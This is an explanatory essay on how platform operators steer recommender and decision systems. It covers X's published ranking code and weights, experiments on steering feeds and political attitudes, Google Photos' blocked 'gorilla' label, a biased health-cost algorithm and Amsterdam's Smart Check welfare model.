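On 15 May, X (2026) released classifiers that detect spam, sort posts into categories and help enforce its policies. It also added new sources of candidates, including one for topics, and a system for keeping advertisements away from sensitive posts. The documentation repeated the sentence about eliminating hand-engineered features. That could still be true of the transformer's inputs while engineers built more rules around the transformer.

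In July, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would give more visibility to posts between mutuals, people who follow each other. He explained that the relevant data "was missing from the algo" and that users' friends had therefore appeared less in their replies, as quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). The May release had listed mutual-follow scores among the data the system fetched about each candidate, so X may have been collecting the information without using it in the ranking.

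The test began on a Friday, and X launched the change late the following Monday. Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back* reports Bier's own results, in which replies rose by 3.15%, original posts by 1.8% and the reach of small accounts by 1.19%. He also told a user that people were sending double the usual number of posts and replies. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller figures unless publicity produced much of the extra activity, and influencers and brands were posting about the change. None of these numbers measures how much more often friends' posts appeared, which is the output X wanted to change.

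In August, X released the weights and 10 to 15 times as much code as before, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, which cites TechCrunch. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers could use them to avoid detection.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of this code with the help of AI, found that the model now made about 60 predictions per post. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5, the same as in 2023. A reply had a weight of 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. These weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of times it happens, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports need a large weight because they are rare. If the model gives a user a 0.01% chance of reporting a post, the penalty is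 0.0001 × 234 = 0.0234, about as much as the post gains from a 4.7% chance of a like.

The developer also found how X had implemented the mutual-follow change. For original posts between mutuals, X adds 15 to the reply weight, raising it from 5 to 20. A mutual's post with a 2% chance of a reply therefore gets 0.40 points for replies instead of 0.10. One with a 0.1% chance gets 0.02 instead of 0.005, which will rarely be enough to change its position in the feed. The change therefore mainly promoted mutuals' posts with a high predicted chance of a reply, and gave their other posts only a small boost.

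After computing the weighted sum, X adjusts the scores further. An author's first post in the feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later ones approach a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. X can also lift a post to around 15th or 16th place if it has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. This rule comes close to the kind of exact command that the weights can't express, because it specifies a type of post and a position.

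X continued to adjust its ranking weights. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who also reads the releases with AI, tracked the weight on a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the next release. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10%, so the weight looks more like one set by hand than one learned from data. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, when a post has the reply label, predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". Mick could not confirm that X had put this into effect, because one of the switches was missing from the public code.

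### Which controls remain

Most controls in the published system are clearly either positive or negative, but every ranking change has some effect in both directions because lowering one post raises those below it.

| Lever | Kind of control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Filters before scoring | Negative | Remove posts from the candidate pool |
| Visibility rules after ranking | Negative | Drop a post or put it behind a warning |
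| Weights on blocks, mutes and reports | Negative | Lower posts likely to provoke these actions |
| Labels for reply, share and click bait | Negative | Cancel the points for the predicted action |
| Discounts for strangers and repeated authors | Negative | Reduce a score by a fixed proportion |
| Weights on likes, replies and shares | Positive | Raise posts likely to attract these actions |
| Mutual-follow bonus | Positive | Raises friends' posts that are likely to get replies |
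| Lift for little-seen authors | Positive | Moves a post to roughly a chosen place |
| New candidate sources | Positive | Make more posts of some type available to rank |
| Retraining | Either | Changes the predictions themselves |

The negative controls are more absolute because a visibility rule applies regardless of a post's score. X also applies these rules more strictly to authors the user doesn't follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author removes 26 of the checks that could hide a post, partly because X tunes some spam classifiers to catch as much spam as possible and accepts that they will flag innocent posts. X can also write a rule for one event in one country. The August code contained a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law.

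However, the architecture allows equally firm rules for promotion. The code that moves a newcomer's post to 16th place could move a public health agency's post to first place, if the candidate pool contained one and X could recognise it. The published code has no such rule, and X has not indicated that it tried and failed to write one.

X can also retrain its models, though the effects are hard to predict. In October 2026 Musk outlined a ranking model that would better predict how long people look at posts, and a retrieval model that would find posts people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X had not disclosed how much influence the new models would have, and that a provocative claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can.

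### Whether X lost fine control

The new system arguably gives X's engineers less direct control over what the feed favours. In the older system, an engineer who wanted more pictures in the feed could find the rule about pictures and change its number. In the new one, any preference for pictures comes from patterns in past behaviour and is spread across the transformer's parameters, so no single number controls it. This can cause problems, as with the missing data on mutuals. X had relied on the model to learn whom people wanted to hear from, and according to Bier, it did not learn enough about their friends.

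Musk's comment on the January release is weak evidence that X couldn't steer its feed. "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements," he wrote, before promising that the public could watch X struggle to improve it. A feed can be dumb because its operator can't steer it or because the operator has steered it towards a poor objective, and Musk didn't say which he meant. He was also advertising X's openness, and his promise of improvements implies that he thought X could make them.

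X's next actions are better evidence. Bier's team identified a specific shortcoming and launched a correction within days. By August the supposedly rule-free system had bonuses, discounts and reserved places, and engineers were still adjusting its weights months later. Because X can restore a rule whenever it needs one, removing the rules made the system less convenient to control but took away little of X's ability to control it. The small gains from the mutual-follow change suggest that the added rules have modest effects on what users do, but X chose a mild version of that rule when it could have multiplied friends' entire scores.

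Knowledge of what the system favours may be the more lasting loss. Engineers can read a preference written as a rule, and so can outsiders if the company publishes the code. A trained model can develop the same preference without anyone writing it down. If supporters of one party reply more often than supporters of another, for example, a model trained on replies may favour the first party's posts even though the code contains no rule about politics. Similarly, even if the new code has no label such as "author_is_elon", the model may still favour Musk's posts, because it could have learned to rank them highly from the behaviour of his many followers.

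This affects negative control as much as positive control. Engineers can delete a written rule that favours one author, but if the model has learned to favour that author, they have to notice the preference, then either counteract it with another rule or retrain the model and check that the preference has gone.

X's openness helps only partly with this. Outsiders can run the pre-trained model that X published in May, but it is a two-layer miniature and may not rank posts as the full model does. On 15 July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check could reveal a hidden switch or an undisclosed boost. To find out whose posts the model itself ranks higher, the auditors would also need to run the full model on real posts and compare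 the scores.

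## Experiments that steer feeds towards a chosen result

X's published code shows which controls its engineers have, but not how well those controls work. Researchers have tested this more directly by choosing a result, trying to steer a recommender towards it, and measuring how often they succeed. Some experiments measure outputs, such as whether a requested topic appears in a feed, and others measure outcomes, mostly people's political attitudes. The experiments on outputs also differ in who does the steering, which matters because someone who can only click has much less power over a recommender than an engineer who can change what it retrieves.

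### Steering by clicking

*Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how far someone can guide a recommender with clicks alone. In its framework, CtrlBench-Rec, language models simulate the users. Each simulated user sees a list of recommendations, clicks on an item or skips the list, and gets a new list that reflects its choice. In the main task, the users try to find as many different items as possible from a target category, such as war films, within a fixed number of rounds. The framework starts with 100 users and groups those that behave alike. It then combines what each group has learned and replaces the group with a single, more skilled user, leaving about 26 users at the end.

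The researchers tried this on five recommendation models, using one dataset of films and another of toys. On the film data, the 26 skilled users found between 3.7% and 27.4% of the target items in 20 rounds, depending on the model. The same number of users clicking at random found between 2.9% and 23.4%. Skill helped, but the choice of model made a much larger difference. A hundred random clickers found more than the 26 skilled users on every model, though they needed more clicks for each item they found.

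Feeds were hard to steer towards little-known items. The skilled users found three of the 44 film noir titles in the film catalogue (6.8%). In a longer test of 200 rounds, the best method levelled off at about 55% of its targets. Zhou, Liu and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the recommender having too little data on the remaining items to connect them with anything a user has clicked.

They also report that romance films were hard to reach, with coverage of only 6.4%. But there were 471 romance films, so 6.4% is about 30 films, ten times as many as for film noir. When clicks are limited, a large category will have low percentage coverage even if the recommender responds well. Limited clicks don't explain the low coverage of film noir, because 26 users with 20 rounds each had up to 520 clicks to find 44 films.

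The recommender was easier to steer when the target was a general mix of interests. In one test, the simulated users began with a strong preference that conflicted with the target. The recommendations barely changed at first, then shifted decisively towards the target around the ninth round.

The 55% ceiling applies to users, who can steer a feed only through what the recommender has learned. An operator can look up all 44 film noirs in its catalogue and insert one into a feed. But the benchmark results suggest that such items rarely reach the candidate pool, so changing the ranking weights would do little to get them into a feed.

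### Editing a written profile

Some newer recommenders describe each user in prose that the user can read and edit. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such systems follow the edits. A language model wrote a profile from 50 films that a real person had rated. The researchers then added a sentence asking for more or less of some topic. The system ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the topic, before and after the edit. The topics included 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies".

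The measure of success is the probability that a randomly chosen film on the topic ranks above a randomly chosen one that is not. It equals 1 if all the films on the topic come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order is random. With 50 films of each kind there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, so a change of 0.01 means a net 25 pairs have switched order.

| Ranking method | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
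|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| The same, with labels that state whether each film fits the topic | +0.130 | −0.168 |
| Similarity between the profile and the film's description | +0.064 | +0.047 |

With the first method, a request for more switched about 119 of the 2,500 pairs in the right direction, and a request for less switched about 67. These effects are small, but requests for more succeeded on 89 of the 94 topics and requests for less on 76. The researchers report extremely strong statistical significance, but this probably overstates the certainty, because they used the same ten people for every topic and treated the results as independent.

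In the first row of the table, asking for more worked better than asking for less, which seems to contradict the asymmetry claim. The second row suggests that the main obstacle was recognising which films fitted the topic. Once the system knew this, both kinds of request became much more effective, and asking for less became the stronger of the two. A film's title and short description often don't reveal whether a dog dies in it, and a request to avoid such films changed the measure by only 0.001. Requests about genres, which are easier to infer from a description, had more than three times the effect of requests about content warnings in both directions.

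In the third row, negative control had the opposite of its intended effect, and users who asked for less of something got more of it. Like X's retrieval step, this method compares lists of numbers, here one for the profile and one for each film's description. A profile that says "no horror films" is closer to a horror film than a profile that never mentions horror. An operator could avoid the problem by handling dislikes separately, but a user who only sees a text box cannot.

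### Meta's editable interests

The two benchmarks use fixed datasets and researchers' own copies of recommendation models. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook, parts of which have been in use for more than a year. Guo and colleagues work for Meta, so they could remove parts of the live system and measure what changed, which no outsider can do.

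CLEAR lets users see and edit a list of their interests. A language model proposes interests from a user's recent activity, and the system drops any supported by too few past actions. In a survey, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. They most often rejected an interest because they had watched such videos without being personally interested in the subject.

A user can delete an interest or add a new one, such as painting. The recommender may have no evidence that this user likes painting, so CLEAR intervenes at several points:

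1. It searches for painting videos and adds them to the candidate pool.
2. It temporarily raises their scores, so that they can compete with videos the recommender already expects the user to like.
3. It can reserve a few of the top places for them.
4. It counts how many painting videos the user has recently seen, promotes them less when the count is high, and fetches more when it falls.

None of these steps retrains the underlying model. The model still learns from the user's responses to the videos, as it would with any others, so it may later recommend painting videos without these steps.

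Among users who watched more than ten videos after adding new interests, an average of 79.6% of those interests produced a matching video that day. A separate AI judge, which Meta had checked against human labels, found that 87.2% of sampled videos matched the interest for which the system had shown them. If no interest had received more than one video and the same error rate applied, about 69% of the new interests would have received a true match. Interests that received several videos would have been more likely to get one.

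Some of those matches would have happened anyway. To find out how many, Guo and colleagues randomly divided users into five groups and removed CLEAR's components one after another. Removing the score boosts lowered same-day delivery by 8.7 percentage points, removing the reserved places lowered it by a further 11.1, and removing the search for extra candidates lowered it by another 13.7. Subtracting the total loss of 33.5 points from the 79.6% figure gives only a rough baseline of 46%, because the experiment defined delivery slightly more narrowly than that figure does. The order of removal may affect how much each component appears to contribute.

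This is good evidence of positive control over outputs. Meta specified that each user should see a video on a stated subject the same day, and made this happen substantially more often by adding ordinary engineering to a trained recommender. Widening the candidate pool contributed most, which fits the result for film noir.

Meta's negative control used a filter to keep out interests that a user had removed, but related videos still appeared among the ordinary recommendations. Lowering the rank of similar videos reduced these same-day reappearances by 11.8%. Guo and colleagues report this as a relative change, so it doesn't show whether Meta was better at adding subjects than at removing them.

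The system also had to limit promotion, because promoting every match would fill a feed with one subject. Counting exposure in real time and recalibrating the limit reduced Meta's measure of this problem by 15.4% compared with counting once a day.

People's reactions to the requested videos were mixed. They liked 11.55% of them, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they also skipped them slightly more often in the first three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. Perhaps people ask for subjects they approve of more than they enjoy, but the reason remains uncertain because the comparison is between different videos rather than randomly assigned groups. An operator that cared only about viewing time could still have a motive to show fewer of these videos, even if it were able to deliver them.

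### Weak buttons and strong operators

Platforms have long offered simpler controls, such as a "not interested" button beside each video. Guo and colleagues cite a 2022 report for the Mozilla Foundation by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, *Does This Button Work?*, whose subtitle calls YouTube's user controls ineffective. Even if pressing a button barely changes a feed, users may be able to steer the recommender in other ways.

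But the operator, not the user, decides how much a press of the button counts. Suppose a recommender gives a subject one point for every video about it that a user has watched and subtracts 10 points for each "not interested". If someone has watched 40 cooking videos, one press lowers the score for cooking to 30, so the cooking videos keep coming. With a penalty of 50, the same press would lower the score to −10. X, for example, repeatedly raised its penalty for a predicted "not interested".

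The operator also decides what the button refers to. One press might mean "not this video", "not this channel" or "nothing about cooking", and a recommender built on the narrowest meaning will keep showing very similar videos. CLEAR avoids some of this ambiguity because it has people name the subject and stores their answer separately from the model's guesses, so later guesses can't overwrite it.

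Meta's removal experiment is direct evidence for the distinction. Users in all five groups could make the same edits, but the edits had much less effect in the groups for which Meta had removed CLEAR's components. The strength of the users' control therefore depended on what the operator had connected to it. An operator that offers a weak button may also have little control over the feed itself, for instance because its software can't recognise cooking videos. But the weak button isn't evidence of this, because an operator may also prefer to give people a button that changes little.

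### Ranking by values

An operator might want a feed to express certain values instead of covering a certain subject. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such feeds, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, achievement and tradition. A language model labelled how strongly each post expressed each value. The system then ranked the posts by a weighted sum of these labels, much as X uses a weighted sum of predicted actions.

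In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, both drawn from the same pool of roughly 270 posts. One version showed the 20 posts that ranked highest for a value the participant held strongly, and the other kept X's order. Participants correctly picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so if people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the feed without guessing in about 52% of trials.

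Participants recognized some values more easily than others. They identified feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but feeds ranked by "interpersonal conformity" only 47.1% of the time, no better than chance. The ranking formula works the same way for both, so the difference probably arises because people and the language model disagree about which posts express conformity, or because X's feed contains few clear examples of it.

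In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the result 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider, but 61.5% if they had moved more than one. On the same assumption about guessing, true recognition fell from about 45% to 23%. An operator that combines several aims in one ranking may therefore produce a feed in which people can't see those aims, even if it follows its formula exactly.

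The new order of posts had almost no correlation with X's own, but the system could only reorder posts that X had already selected. Participants used the system for a single session, so the experiments provide evidence about its outputs and how people perceive them, but not about lasting effects.

### From feeds to political attitudes

Most research on outcomes has been about affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 30 has a gap of 50.

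During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta on a series of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They removed reshared posts from some users' feeds, demoted sources that shared the user's politics, removed political advertisements, or replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The feeds changed, and the chronological feed in particular altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less. However, none of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

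A later experiment on X did change attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues describe it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed each time it loaded and sent the posts, about 35 at a time, to the researchers' server. Software there identified the political posts and moved those expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down before the feed appeared. After ten days, the treatment had changed the thermometer gap by 2.1 degrees.

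The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The Meta experiments changed broad categories of content, such as all reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and most of those posts may have had little influence on how people felt about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts that seemed most likely to affect those feelings. They also studied a different platform several years later, which may explain some of the difference.

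### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) expanded the browser-extension method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They ran a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries, and added two of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' usual ranking.

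The first algorithm moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. The second did the same and also moved down insults and expressions of outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and the fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value. The fifth inserted news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each user's interests.

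The five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this makes the average treated person less polarised than about 51% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-term growth in the United States, which has averaged 0.6 degrees a year, so the effect would offset about two and a half years of growth.

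The statistical evidence for this result is moderate. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten outcomes and found significant effects on three. With ten tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one false positive for every two such studies. People also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for analysis, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed.

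The researchers found two other significant effects. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

These results bear on the asymmetry claim because the algorithms mostly worked by adding or promoting posts. Considered separately, two of the five significantly reduced polarisation. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other inserted news. A third, which only promoted constructive posts, did not have a significant effect. This is weak evidence that demotion made the difference, because two results can fall just either side of the significance threshold without being reliably different. The news algorithm also reduced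 polarisation, though it was not designed to suppress anything.

Stray and colleagues had a reason to favour promotion, because research suggests that most people rarely see misleading or untrustworthy posts. Removing those posts therefore changes most feeds very little. Such posts are easy to block because they are rare, but their rarity may also explain why blocking them changes few attitudes.

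### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A feed algorithm can also produce outcomes nobody asked for. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recorded which feed each participant had been using, then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

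The choice of feed had a large effect on what users saw. Among participants who let the researchers record their feeds, posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%) and somewhat more conservative posts (17.1% compared with 14.6%). X could have more than doubled the share of news in these users' algorithmic feeds by switching them to the chronological setting.

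Turning the algorithm on also changed opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise and viewed Ukraine's president less favourably. The switch moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Their party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change.

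Turning the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, those who switched to the chronological one differed from those who stayed by 0.017 standard deviations on the same index, which is indistinguishable from zero. This comparison included 3,759 people, about three times as many as the 1,206 in the comparison that found an effect, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the result.

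The accounts people follow probably explain this. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these participants had returned to the chronological feed, it would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. When long-standing users of the algorithm switched it off, they stopped getting its recommendations but still followed the accounts it had led them to follow.

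If this is right, turning off the algorithm did not reverse its effect, at least within seven weeks. An operator could therefore have complete negative control over an output and still fail to undo its effects. This might also explain the lack of effect in Meta's chronological-feed experiment, since its participants had used an algorithm for years before it. Experiments in which people left Facebook completely had stronger effects. Deactivating accounts in 2018 reduced polarisation, perhaps because it cut people off from the accounts they followed as well as the recommendations.

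However, the experiment tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and off in different people, who had chosen different feeds beforehand. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. For example, people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may react more strongly when they have to use it. A firmer test would turn the algorithm on for people who had never used it, wait for their opinions to change, and then turn it off again.

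The shift in opinion does not show that X had positive control over its users' politics either. Gauthier and colleagues found only an average shift, concentrated among Republicans and independents, and they had no evidence about what X intended. Someone at X would not learn from this experiment which setting to change to move Democrats in the other direction.

### What outsiders' trials can show about operators

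Researchers with a browser extension have fewer tools than the company that runs the platform. They can reorder the few dozen posts that the platform sends, and sometimes add others, but they can't change how the platform builds its pool of candidate posts. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, although their participants could also use the same platforms on their phones. If such a trial succeeds in changing outputs, the company could almost certainly do at least as much, and it might succeed even where a trial fails.

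Long-run effects are harder to predict because people adapt. In an experiment with a few thousand users, writers have no reason to notice the new ranking. If a platform adopted it for everyone, writers would learn which posts it favours, as publishers did after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effect on polarisation, since writers would have a reason to write more constructive posts. But writers could also learn to imitate the features of posts that the software classifies as constructive, and the ranking would then promote posts that only seem constructive.

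A longer trial removes some of this uncertainty. Earlier research suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform, so a six-month experiment probably captures their settled behaviour better than Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day one. It still can't show how writers would respond to the change, because most of their readers haven't experienced it. The platform may also alter its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers, and both the treatment and control groups then see different feeds from the ones the researchers meant to study.

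Average effects are also a poor measure of reliability. A fall of 1.5 degrees could mean that nearly everyone became slightly less hostile, or that a few people changed a great deal while most did not change at all. A missile planner wants to know how often an order will succeed, and an operator trying to reduce polarisation would want to know how likely it is to succeed with each user. CLEAR reports a success rate for outputs, with about four in five requests producing a video the same day, but none of the experiments on attitudes reports one for changes in attitude.

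Researchers also don't have to accept the losses that a platform might face from the rankings they test. Jason Burton, who took part in a Danish experiment on alternatives to engagement-based ranking, concluded that it is possible to design feeds that "don't divide or mislead people". University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* adds that platforms may hesitate to use such algorithms if they threaten the business model. A loss of 0.37 minutes a day per Facebook user is trivial to a researcher, but Facebook's managers had earlier been reluctant to accept a ranking change that reduced interaction.

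## Three attempts to repair decision systems

A recommender can make many small mistakes without much harm, because users scroll past them. When software classifies or scores people, a single mistake can insult someone or deprive them of medical help, and if the mistakes mainly affect one group, the software discriminates. Three operators tried different repairs for such faults. Google removed an output from its photo app, the maker of an American health-care algorithm tested a new objective, and the city of Amsterdam adjusted the data behind a welfare model before abandoning it.

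### The label Google removed

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015. The app labels what it recognises in people's pictures so they can search for, say, cats or lakes. Within a couple of months Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

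More than two years later, WIRED used Google Photos to search 40,000 images for animals. *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports that the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words.

The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a smaller test that reporters ran with 44 images. Google's app still found no gorillas, and the block seemed to have grown, because searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" that had worked for WIRED now failed too, although the collection contained both animals. The only primates the app could find were lemurs. Apple's app had the same gap. Amazon's returned a mixture of primates when the reporters searched for gorillas, so Amazon had apparently accepted imprecise results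 where Google preferred none.

It is unclear whether the block remains in 2026. Google has added an optional search, Ask Photos, that uses its Gemini AI model to answer questions about a user's pictures. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (2026) reports complaints that Ask Photos handles some searches worse than the old search did. But a poor search tool could miss a gorilla even if nobody had blocked the word, so only a new test of both searches would show whether the block remains.

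### Why deletion was easier than correct labelling

"Never show the label 'gorilla'" is a safety property that a program can enforce by checking a single word, without analyzing the photo. "Show the label only on gorillas" is also a prohibition, but to enforce it the program must distinguish gorillas from people, which it had failed to do.

Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it before the launch. Google could correct both problems, but it couldn't easily guarantee that the mistake would never recur. Google reported in 2025 that the app held over 9 trillion photos and videos. If a trillion of these showed people, and the software mistook a person for a gorilla only once in a billion photos, it would still make 1,000 such mistakes. Google would also struggle to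 confirm a rate that low. To be 95% confident, it would have to check about three billion photos of people without finding a mistake.

Even so, Google appears to have left the label out more by choice than because it couldn't recognise gorillas. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, the company's image search tool, it returned photos of other gorillas but didn't name the animal. Google's spokesman, Michael Marconi, said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who helped found Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people rarely need to label a gorilla and the mistake repeats an old racist insult.

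That is a sound argument about one label, but a weaker defence of the underlying software, since removing a word doesn't teach a model to recognise dark-skinned people. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 a Google image labeller labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". The block also prevents users from seeing whether Google has reduced the original error to almost nothing.

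### Predicting cost instead of need

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps decide who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial product. They compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

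The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The software didn't use race. It was built to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, which its maker treated as a stand-in for need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. They point to obstacles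 that keep even insured people from care, such as transport, jobs and childcare, as well as discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of doctors.

Two hypothetical patients have the same four chronic illnesses. Care for the first costs $9,000 a year, while care for the second costs $7,200 because she can't get time off work to see specialists. A perfect predictor of cost will rank the first patient higher, so making the predictor more accurate doesn't help the second.

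### Changing the objective

A model's label is the quantity it learns to predict (a different use of the word from the labels in Google Photos), so choosing the label sets the objective. Unlike X's ranking score, which combines many weighted predictions, a score based on a single prediction has no weights to adjust, so the operator has to retrain the model on a new label to change the objective.

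Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
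| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A new label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an operator whose programme is partly meant to save money.

The researchers then contacted the product's maker, which repeated their analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, they kept the existing model and its inputs but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

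This is strong evidence of positive control over outputs. The goal was specific, that patients with equal scores should be equally sick, and one identifiable change largely achieved it. Some improvement was to be expected, though, because the new objective included health and the test measured health. The result also comes from stored records, and the study doesn't show that any hospital had used the new scores or that any patient had received better care because of them. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they were working with the maker, unpaid, towards including such improvements in a future version.

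The hospital already had some human oversight, but it achieved little. Doctors could enrol patients whom the software had ranked lower. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores at its actual enrolment rates. That difference is well within the range of chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors may not have noticed the pattern because each saw one patient at a time, and the bias appears only when somebody compares thousands.

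Other decision systems have similar problems with their labels. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing software that predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look, and hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings. Hospitals can check a cost prediction against diagnoses and blood tests, but an operator whose only records are its own staff's judgements has no obvious replacement label. Amsterdam was in that position when it built its welfare model.

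### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were selecting them by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. Smart Check couldn't reject applicants, but investigators could demand bank statements from those it flagged or visit their homes, so a wrongful flag was itself harmful.

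The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes their history of the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains their tests. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

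Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type whose predictions are easier to trace than most.

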